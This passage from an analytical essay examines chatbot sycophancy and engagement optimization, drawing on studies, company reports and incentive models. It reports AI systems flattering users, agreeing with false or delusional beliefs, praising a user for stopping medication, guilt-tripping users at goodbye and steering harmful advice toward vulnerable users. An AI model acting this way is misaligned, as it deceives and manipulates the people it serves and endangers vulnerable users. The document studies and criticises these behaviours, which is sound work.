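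Among people with the same daily use, those assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. Even this comparison is less certain than it looks, because the more expressive voice led people to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, a typical user of that voice is being compared with an unusually keen text user, so the result mixes the effect of the voice with differences between the people.

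In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. They also compared very heavy users of voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

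The survey showed weaker signs of dependence than the worry about it might suggest. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend or to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and most people in both groups did neither. Both groups said it helped them cope with difficult situations. The respondents volunteered by answering a pop-up, so they may differ from other users, and people are not always good judges of whether something helps them. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked short-term chatbot use to reduced loneliness.

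Companion apps can also hold people's attention without pleasing them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The apps often replied with appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something by leaving. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, but also made them more inclined to give up the app.

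Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often. Rewarding longer sessions would instead encourage replies that delay goodbyes. Users might give low approval ratings to replies that do this through guilt, since people resent them, but they are less likely to give low ratings to flattery, which people tend to like.

### Psychosis and suicide

The most widely quoted figures on severe distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the percentage of weekly users whose conversations showed possible signs of a problem. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

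| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. Different people may show signs in different weeks, so the number affected over a year could be larger than any weekly figure.

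OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, partly because its detection system wrongly flags some people. In a hypothetical example, 300 in a million users show signs of psychosis. A detector finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. That makes about 740 flagged users, close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but about two-thirds of them are false alarms, and the detector misses 60 real cases. Even a perfect detector could not make a clinical diagnosis, because it only finds signs in text.

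A larger problem is that the figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many of them. OpenAI did not report how many users were already unwell or whether their condition got worse. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but note that it is unclear which causes which.

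Individual cases give stronger evidence about what chatbots said. GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication, and the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from people in real trouble. According to OpenAI, a court has combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. Such records can show that a chatbot encouraged a dangerous belief, but it is much harder to tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot. They also rarely include people who came to no harm or whom a chatbot helped. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide.

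The experiments make harm of this kind plausible. Flattery made people surer that they were right, warm models agreed with more false beliefs when users were sad, and Williams and colleagues trained a model that targeted a vulnerable minority of simulated users. But none of these studies measured psychosis or suicidal behaviour, and experimenters could not ethically try to cause either. Small average effects on healthy volunteers are not a reliable estimate of the risk to someone with a serious illness, which could be much higher or have a different cause.

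OpenAI's own tests show that the chatbot's behaviour in these conversations can change considerably. Clinicians compared an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that the update gave 39% fewer undesirable responses about psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. On an automated test of severe symptoms, the update met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 released that August. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these results do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The clinicians disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases. The tests graded responses, and OpenAI did not report whether users became less ill.

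A company could use an A/B test to check whether signs of psychosis become more common with the more flattering version of a chatbot, but such harm would be hard to detect. In a hypothetical test with 100,000 users per version, a rate of 0.07% would produce about 70 flagged users in one group. If the flattering version raised the rate by a third, the other group would have about 93. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a standard significance test would miss it. At ChatGPT's scale in 2025, the same increase would mean roughly 190,000 more people flagged each week. A company would need a much larger or longer test to detect the increase, and would have to decide in advance to look for it.

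## Misaligned AI or a conflict between company and user

Even if a company ran that test and found that flattery made some users ill, people could still disagree about whether the chatbot was misaligned, because the answer depends on whose goal the chatbot should serve.

The strongest objection to the misalignment claim judges the chatbot by the company's goal. If a company wants engagement and its chatbot delivers it, the chatbot is doing its job. Users who suffer have a dispute with the company, as a gambler might with a casino. Better alignment methods would not help these users and could hurt them by making the chatbot hold their attention more reliably.

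One common definition of misalignment supports the objection that engagement-optimized chatbots reflect a conflict between company and user rather than misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Other definitions are broader. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes misaligned systems as optimizing for goals that leave out or conflict with important values, and argues that the language models of the time were sometimes misaligned.

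Two examples in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) illustrate the objection most clearly. A developer named Mark builds a recommender system to maximize engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarization. In one version, Mark finds out and changes nothing. The system then has what they call direct alignment, because it pursues its operator's goals, but it lacks social alignment, because it harms everyone else. In the other version, Mark is dismayed, and the same outcome is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The recommender could be identical in both versions, with only Mark's attitude differing.

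Misalignment can be a fact about an AI system even though it depends on whose goals the system is compared with. Many ordinary properties are relative in this way, as when a ladder is long enough for one wall and too short for another. Likewise, a chatbot can be aligned with its maker's sales target and misaligned with its user at the same time. The objection establishes only that the chatbot is aligned with the sales target.

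### Four reference points

At least four goals can serve as the standard:

- **The developer's stated intention** is what the company has said or written that the model should do, for example in OpenAI's Model Spec.
- **The developer's commercial aim** is what the business gains from, such as revenue, growth or retention.
- **The user's considered interest** is what the user would want from the chatbot after some reflection and with the relevant facts.
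- **Society's interest** covers everyone else whom the chatbot affects, such as the other person in a user's quarrel.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, base their account of alignment on the relations among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and one of the six patterns they list is favouring the developer over the user. They also describe technologies that optimize engagement at the expense of well-being as misalignment "in the wild". On their account, the objection that engagement-optimized chatbots reflect a conflict between company and user correctly identifies who gains and who loses, but that conflict is one type of misalignment.

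A critic could object that this argument wins by widening the definition of misalignment. That is partly fair, but the narrow definition is also a choice. If only the developer's intention counts, even a chatbot that a fraudster builds to empty pensioners' bank accounts is aligned. The wide definition can include too much, because every profitable product favours its seller in some way. Gabriel and Keeling use the word "disproportionately" to separate exploitation from ordinary business, and they would judge what is disproportionate by principles that emerge from fair public deliberation. Until people agree on such principles, calling a chatbot misaligned in this sense is partly a judgement about fairness.

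Whichever standard people use, they need to set it before judging outcomes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if bad outcomes count as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. Stated intentions are the easiest standard to set in advance, because documents have dates, and a user's considered interest is the hardest. Gabriel and Keeling offer a usable approximation of that interest by proposing that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them, when they ask, in the way they expect. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan expects an assessment, while someone who turns to a companion chatbot after a terrible day may expect only comfort, which a warm reply provides.

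Considered interests also vary between people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users and found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies on purpose. Like a thumbs-up, this finding shows what some people want but can't show whether the affirmation did them good. Other users on the forum compared their attachment to ChatGPT's praise to an addiction. Still, the fact that some people seek affirmation on purpose is a reason not to count every agreeable reply as a failure.

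Society's interest raises a similar difficulty because people disagree about what is good. Korinek and Balwit therefore use only the rankings that people generally agree on. If nearly everyone prefers outcome A to B and C but people are split between B and C, a system violates social alignment by choosing B over A, but not by choosing B over C. By this test, a chatbot that praises someone for stopping medication during an apparent psychotic episode is socially misaligned, but one that offers adults a romance probably is not, since people are divided about whether that is bad.

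### Three cases against the four standards

The four standards give different results for Meta's assistant that learned to say "Sending Love", OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Meta's character model.

| Standard | Assistant that said goodbye to collect hearts | GPT-4o update | Character model tuned for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's stated intention | Misaligned: the team expected the hearts to improve tone | Misaligned: the Model Spec said to avoid sycophancy | Aligned: engagement was the declared goal |
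| Developer's commercial aim | Probably misaligned: a goodbye invites the user to leave | Aligned in the A/B tests, doubtful after the outcry | Aligned in seven of the eight versions after launch |
| User's considered interest | Mildly misaligned: answers became less helpful | Misaligned for users it misled, unknown for the rest | Unknown: Meta reported no measure of it |
| Society's interest | Little sign of a conflict | Misaligned where it fuelled anger or rash acts | Unknown |

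The objection fails in the case of the goodbyes, which can be explained without corporate greed. Han and colleagues thought their predictor of hearts would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. A farewell in reply to gibberish doesn't improve the tone, help the user or keep anyone on the app. This is close to what Gabriel and Keeling call misaligned "simpliciter", where the system harms someone and benefits no one.

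The GPT-4o update met one of the two developer standards and failed the other. It did well on measures that OpenAI used to choose a release, but it broke a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then withdrew the update, even though employees said that people came back to that version more often. A company that wanted only return visits would have been slower to do that, so the withdrawal suggests that the A/B test measured only part of what OpenAI wanted, even commercially. It does not prove that OpenAI put its written rules first, or refute the cynical view that the Model Spec was for show, because OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, which is also a commercial reason.

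The objection holds for the character model if alignment is judged by the company's goals. Nie and colleagues treated gains in engagement as the "primary indicators of success", and nearly every version increased engagement. Anyone who calls this model misaligned must mean misaligned with its users or with society, and needs evidence that Meta did not publish. Because Meta openly pursued engagement, this is the clearest conflict of interest of the three and the weakest example of a technical failure.

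### What a company leaves out of its instructions

It is a simplification to say that a company "wants engagement". Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation, and almost all contracts are incomplete. A firm that pays a salesperson on commission does not write into her contract that she mustn't tell customers to stop taking their medication. Law, custom and common sense supply that term, and a court may enforce it.

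Alignment researchers have applied this theory to the rewards that developers use in training. A reward is also an incomplete statement of what its designer wants. A person would fill the gaps from law and custom, but a training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. A company can therefore get the engagement it asked for through behaviour it would have prohibited if it had thought of it.

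Language models complicate the comparison because their training data includes a great deal about law and custom. A chatbot can usually explain why it is wrong to flatter a person in a crisis. But this helps only if training also rewards the chatbot for avoiding such flattery, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may encourage it.

Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: the principal (the party handing over the task) works out what it wants, conveys that to the agent, and has the agent turn it into the right actions. By April 2025 OpenAI had worked out that it did not want sycophancy, but it conveyed something else in training, because the new reward gave credit for replies that users liked. In Meta's character project, none of the three steps obviously failed, at least judged by the declared goal.

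An obvious weakness of the argument from incomplete contracts is that after any scandal, a company can claim that decency was an unwritten term all along. How the company behaves once it knows about a harm is better evidence of its goals. If Mark learns about the polarization and carries on, he can't plausibly say that avoiding it was part of his goal. Neither can a company that finds that its most engaging version makes some users worse off, and keeps it. From then on, the objection is correct about that company's aims, and the users' complaint is about its decision to keep that version.

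### Whether misalignment requires goals

Some people reject the word "misaligned" for a different reason. They argue that a flattering chatbot has no goals of its own, so it can't be aligned or misaligned. Experts are divided on this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals." Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as pursuing a goal, even if the goal arises differently from a person's.

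*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the system's designers would not endorse, which avoids the dispute. A reason is intrinsic if the AI system could in principle have predicted it, so it must be present in the system or its training process. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake and not misalignment, because the harm depends on a fact outside the system.

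GPT-4o's flattery looks like intrinsic misalignment by this test, because rewards in training probably caused it and OpenAI rejected the result. The test doesn't depend on whether the model "wanted" approval. By the same test, Meta's character model is not misaligned as long as its designers endorse engagement as the reason for its behaviour. The definition therefore resolves the argument about goals but not the conflict-of-interest objection, because the designers' endorsement is still the standard.

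Korinek and Balwit consider it reasonable to attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict what it will do. "It is trying to collect hearts" predicts Meta's endless farewells fairly well, but "it repeats what earned hearts in training" predicts them equally well and assumes less. The two descriptions predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations. A system that pursued hearts as a goal would find new ways to get them and might resist a change that reduced them. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o resisted its withdrawal.

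Whether a chatbot has goals of its own therefore matters less to whether it counts as misaligned than to how dangerous it is. Gabriel and Keeling's list also includes an assistant that favours itself at the user's expense, for example by manipulating the user to serve its own goals. This is closest to what alignment researchers fear in more capable systems, and none of the three cases clearly fits it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users came somewhat closer, because it gave harmful advice selectively to the users who would reward it, but this behaviour doesn't show that the model had a persistent aim.

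### Companies as misaligned optimizers

Another reply to the objection is that the chatbot does serve the company, but the company is the misaligned system. Korinek and Balwit's definition of an agent covers organizations as well as people and machines, so a business that pursues profit can be misaligned with society in the same sense as a recommender. They also argue that setting an AI system's goals and designing an employee's incentives are fundamentally the same problem. A manager who cannot change a worker's dislike of hard work pays a bonus instead, just as a programmer who has to build on clumsy old software uses workarounds.

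A chatbot can be seen as the end of a chain that runs from users' interests to the company's aims to the training reward. In a hypothetical example, users' interests and the company's aims have a correlation of 0.6, and the company's aims and the training reward have a correlation of 0.9. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, the reward's correlation with users' interests is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Perfect training methods would raise it only to 0.6, while raising the first correlation to 0.9 by bringing the company's aims closer to users' interests would raise it to 0.81 without any change in training. If the two starting correlations were swapped, better training would help more than changing the company's aims. These figures apply before heavy optimization, which can weaken either link.

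The comparison between a company and a misaligned AI has limits. A company contains people who can object, as OpenAI's testers did, pursues several aims at once, and is subject to laws written for companies. And if any conflict between profit and welfare makes a company a misaligned optimizer, the term also covers every tobacco firm and doesn't identify anything specific to AI. Korinek and Balwit avoid part of this problem by noting that society permits some harms. People broadly accept that a firm may hurt a rival by making a better product and taking its customers, but they don't generally accept flattery that leads someone into a bad decision.

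If a company's aims diverge from users' interests, a model that faithfully follows those aims will diverge from those interests too, affecting everyone who uses it. The comparison is most useful for correcting the original objection on this point, since the objection treats the model's alignment with the company as reassuring, or at least as settling the matter for alignment researchers.

### Intent, blame and mechanism

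The three cases seem to differ clearly in intent. Meta's character team set out to raise engagement, while OpenAI did not set out to make a sycophantic chatbot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves intent out of its definition of an LLM dark pattern, which is a manipulative or deceptive way of steering users in conversation. The definition includes patterns that designers plan, such as tuning a model to maximize screen time, and patterns that emerge unplanned from training. It is based on the effect on users because outsiders usually can't tell whether a pattern was planned.

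In a single training run, the algorithm receives data and rewards, but not the developer's intentions. The same data and rewards produce the same tendencies whether the person who chose them was careless or calculating. Someone predicting how a chatbot will behave can therefore mostly ignore intent, though it still matters for assigning blame.

Over a series of releases, a developer's intent helps shape the chatbot, because people choose the next reward, decide what the A/B test measures and pick the version to ship. A developer who regards flattery as a fault will add a test for it, while one who regards it as a selling point will keep the flattering versions. After ten releases the two chatbots could be very different, even if both companies began with the same model.

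Users do not agree about blame either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, in eleven scenarios. Some participants blamed the company, some the model and some the user, and many described the responsibility as shared or unclear. They often missed flattery and politeness because these resemble normal chatbot behavior. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a company can't rely on users' complaints to learn when it has gone too far.

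### Better training, duties to users, or both

If a model departs from its developer's stated intention, the natural remedy is technical. Developers can change the rewards, limit how strongly they optimize for them, and test for the unwanted behaviour before launch. Meta's goodbyes are an example, since the company's own team found the fault and suggested a fix that nobody had a reason to oppose.

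If the model serves its developer at the user's expense, the company may never use a technical fix, or may use the same technique to raise engagement. Users then need a claim on the company. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe fiduciary duties, like those of a trustee to a beneficiary, to people who rely on their assistants over long periods. Such duties arise when one party undertakes to act for another and controls interests that the other cannot protect alone. Lange argues that the design itself is such an undertaking, because an assistant built to seem attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it.

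The duty of loyalty forbids a developer to put its own interests above the user's. Lange applies it differently to three kinds of measure:

- Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the proxy fails and leaves it alone because a correction would cost engagement.
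- Retention and revenue measures put the developer in a conflict of interest whenever they shape how the assistant treats users.

A conflict of this last kind breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed or means harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own venture has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. This makes duties useful where harm is hard to measure, as it is for Meta's character model. It also means that critics can't use a breach of loyalty as evidence that users are worse off.

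After April 2025, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version that was still somewhat sycophantic, reportedly to keep that version's technical gains. On Lange's account, this looks like a question of competence rather than loyalty. It would become a question of loyalty if internal documents showed that OpenAI kept the milder flattery because it feared losing daily users.

Lange's account of why users are vulnerable suggests that it would not be enough for a company to declare its conflict of interest, although *AI loyalty* (2020) considers the objection that users could then decide for themselves. Users can't see the training data or the tests, and a reply meant to keep them talking can look helpful when taken on its own. Lange instead asks developers to remove the conflict if they can. If they can't, they should neutralize it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement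 from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and by letting independent reviewers examine the training. If neither works, they have to stop the conflicted activity.

Neutralizing the conflict is harder for a chatbot than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a client or a court can compare the two. In a chatbot, the engagement metric may have shaped the replies themselves, and Lange concedes that his proposed remedies depend on engineers learning to disentangle the two. The wider proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries has also met serious objections, including that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange limits his version to assistants that people use over long periods and presents it as a complement to regulation.

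Both remedies are needed for problems like the GPT-4o update. OpenAI needed a better reward and a test for sycophancy, but it also needed a reason to act on its testers' doubts when the usage figures looked good. A company with duties but no methods would have to guess what benefits its users, even if it were willing to help them. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a user's own goals, and offering a mode trained on them. Users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think along with them or challenge them, and could overrule it. Because the mode would be optional, it would not impose a company's idea of well-being on people who came for comfort. But the default chatbot, which most people would probably go on using, would still be trained on approval.

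## Whether competition corrects the problem

If a company lost customers because its chatbot flattered them, it might make the default more candid even if no law required it. Defenders of the market can point to the GPT-4o update, which users mocked in public and OpenAI withdrew within days. Businesses that pay for AI also need correct answers. VentureBeat warned that a sycophantic model built into a company's software might agree to harmful business decisions or pass false information to other AI agents. A company that loses money this way can switch to another provider.

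A company's reputation can also suffer, and rivals try to increase the damage. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, Anthropic ridiculed the move in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. Anthropic also competes on avoiding sycophancy. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the tests Anthropic ran on the model, rates it well ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic presumably thinks some customers care about the difference.

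OpenAI itself made a version of the market argument in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says its goals match its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul".

### Customers who like the product

The argument that competition will correct the problem assumes that customers can tell help from flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to return for similar advice. Someone who thinks the advice was good has no reason to complain or switch.

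The worst harm may also affect too few people to matter commercially. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. Their count is surely incomplete, but even if 10,000 such users had left, ChatGPT would have lost only about one in 80,000 of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress when the first reports arrived, so it did not know how common distress was.

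ChatGPT kept growing while GG, the milder sycophantic version, was the default. It had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025 and 800 million that autumn. Free access and new features may explain the growth, so it does not show that people came for the flattery. But too few users left because of the flattery to stop the growth.

Pressure from business customers affects only some chatbot users. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that over 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Consumers would benefit from the accuracy that businesses demand if a developer sold everyone the same model, but developers can tune a consumer version separately. Willison notes that ChatGPT ran on a custom version of GPT-4o.

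Customers sometimes complain about candour too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and compared the change to losing a friend. In mid-October Altman moved to satisfy them, saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company was moving back towards warmth under pressure from users, six months after other vocal users had pushed it away from flattery. A model can be warm without agreeing with falsehoods, but warmth and such agreement rose together in the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained.

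### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In its August 2025 post, it said that it did not want to hold people's attention and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same post, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, a measure that reportedly counted in HH's favour in April.

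OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises not to optimize for time spent, but the promise doesn't cover return visits. A person who seeks reassurance for three minutes every morning adds little to time spent but counts as a daily user. Chai's experiments showed that the two measures can diverge. Return visits are probably the better proxy for usefulness, since people go back to useful tools. But people also go back to things they depend on, and the return rate alone can't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

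The clearest sign of commercial pressure is the "Code Orange" that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared to all employees in October 2025. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

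OpenAI could have tried to reach its 5% goal with faster answers or better search, so the goal doesn't show that it planned to flatter people. But the argument that the market will correct the problem depends on competition discouraging flattery, and here competition made a less flattering model look like a business problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. The employees' account supports the narrower claim that OpenAI chose between versions partly by how often people came back, and later set a target for daily use.

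### What each source of revenue rewards

By late 2026, OpenAI earned money from consumer subscriptions, business contracts, usage-based access to its models, and advertising. The table lists the incentives that three kinds of pricing seem to create. These incentives are inferences from how each kind of pricing works, not findings about what OpenAI has done.

| Pricing | Who pays | What brings in more money | How flattery could pay |
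|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Users | Sign-ups and renewals | People renew because the chatbot pleases them |
| Charge per use | Software developers and businesses | More text processed | Conversations run longer, if the buyer wants that or fails to notice |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Clicks and purchases | People visit more often and feel good about buying |

A flat subscription gives a company no direct reason to prolong a conversation, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue. The most profitable subscribers write little but renew, and renewal is still a measure of approval, though a slower one than a thumbs-up. Most people also pay nothing, and a company that wants more subscribers must first keep these free users coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025 that about 5% of users subscribed.

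A developer that charges per use earns more when its chatbot is used more, but a business customer pays for every wasted word and so has good reason to test what it buys. The customer's scrutiny offers no such protection if it runs a companion app and wants long conversations.

Advertising grew quickly in 2026 but remained a small part of OpenAI's revenue. In August it reached an annualized $1 billion, nearly 2.5% of the company's total, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by late October the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, but the vast majority of users are on these two plans.

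Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains how ChatGPT picks an ad. A model infers from the conversation what the user might want to buy and writes one or more search queries. If a user asks about a hiking trip and later about a shoe brand, the query might combine the two. If personalization is on, the model also considers nonsensitive information from past conversations. The system then retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and runs an auction among the best. OpenAI says that showing no ad is a normal, successful outcome.

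Most ChatGPT ad campaigns pay for clicks or other results, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). A long, intimate conversation therefore earns nothing from those campaigns unless it leads to such a result. OpenAI's rules also barred ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics. This makes advertising in ChatGPT less of a threat to lonely users than a comparison with social media feeds suggests.

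Advertising still rewards frequent use. Digiday cites a forecast by New Street Research that commercial chats on ChatGPT will grow from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of chats carrying ads rises from 20% to 28%. If the commercial chats are the ones carrying ads, the total number of chats would have to grow about sixfold. The forecast would then depend much more on growth in chatting than on OpenAI showing ads in a larger share of chats.

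Ads could also distort advice about spending. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is a chatbot telling someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself", which an advertiser would also want the user to hear. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, and it reported in a March 2026 update that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust (OpenAI, 2026). But those measures could miss a bias that users do not notice.

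OpenAI later weakened a related promise. Its documentation used to state that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that partnerships did not influence them. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*, by November 2026 the documentation said only that the results are not ads. The change removes an assurance but doesn't show that partners influence the results. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes that regulators require strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that work on alignment. Anthropic avoids this conflict by keeping ads out of Claude, but it still depends on customers renewing.

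### A game between two firms

An invented game shows how competition could sustain flattery even when flattery lowers the firms' profits. Two firms each choose whether to offer a candid chatbot or a flattering one. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit, and the second is firm B's.

| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A flatters | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

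If B is candid, A earns 13 by flattering and 10 by being candid. If B flatters, A earns 9 by flattering and 6 by being candid. Flattering earns A 3 more either way, so it is a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both flatter and earn 9, although both would earn 10 if they were candid.

Suppose flattery carries an expected cost c, from lost customers, a scandal or a lawsuit. A flattering firm then earns 13 − c against a candid rival and 9 − c against a flattering one. Candour pays better in both cases once c exceeds 3. If the cost is smaller, both firms still flatter. At c = 2, for example, each earns 7.

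A penalty's expected cost is its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a firm has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter the firm, which is three times what it earns when both firms are candid. The chance of being caught is lower when users enjoy the flattery and when nobody can trace the harm, so even a heavy penalty may deter very little.

The game leaves out reputation, because the firms play only once. Suppose they play indefinitely, and each stays candid until the other flatters, then flatters in every later round. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying candid is worth 10/(1 − δ), and flattering first is worth 13 + 9δ/(1 − δ). Candour is at least as profitable if δ is 0.75 or more, so firms that care enough about the future could remain candid without an outside penalty.

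For this to work, each firm must notice when the other starts flattering users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, found that the same API endpoint behaved in completely the opposite way when retested two months later. A rival or customer relying on the earlier test would have been wrong about the product.

Customers also differ in whether they want flattery. In a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, nearly half the people who tried three styles of chatbot did not choose the flattering one. A firm with a candid chatbot could build a business on those customers, and a firm with a flattering one might lose enough of them that its 13 falls below 10. But if customers sort themselves this way, the flattering chatbot keeps the people who like flattery most. They may include the people it harms most, and the market would not protect them.

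Finally, the firms in the game know whether they are flattering people, but real firms may not. OpenAI says that it did not intend the sycophancy in HH. A penalty can't deter a fault that a company doesn't know it has, though it can give the company a reason to look for one. Outsiders also can't put real figures into the table without OpenAI's unpublished A/B results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, competition for approval gave small models only modest gains in persuasion, so the temptation to flatter could be weaker than in the table.

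### What tests found in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. From a million conversations in March and April, the company kept about 639,000 from different users and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

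The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations about personal guidance, so they accounted for roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

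Users themselves pressed for agreement, pushing back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. Anthropic invented training scenarios based on typical patterns of pushback. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles.

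Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in the relationship test that followed, and it improved in other areas too. The test was hard in that the new model had to continue conversations in which earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic. Choosing conversations this way could also exaggerate the improvement, because if they included Opus 4.6's own occasional failures, that model might also have done better on a second try. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training data, since much else changed between the models.

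Later Claude models may not have improved much further. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations that included user wellbeing. It also described Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to its earlier models. These evaluations cover more than sycophancy, so they are only a rough guide to it.

Developers measured most of the reported improvement themselves, but there are some outside checks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's figures and two outside studies. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, from Bulgaria's public broadcaster (БНТ Новини), covers Google's results and a German experiment.

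| Model | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half Opus 4.6's sycophancy rate on relationships | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | Over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier models | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | Less sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions than GPT-4o | *LLM Spirals of Delusion* |
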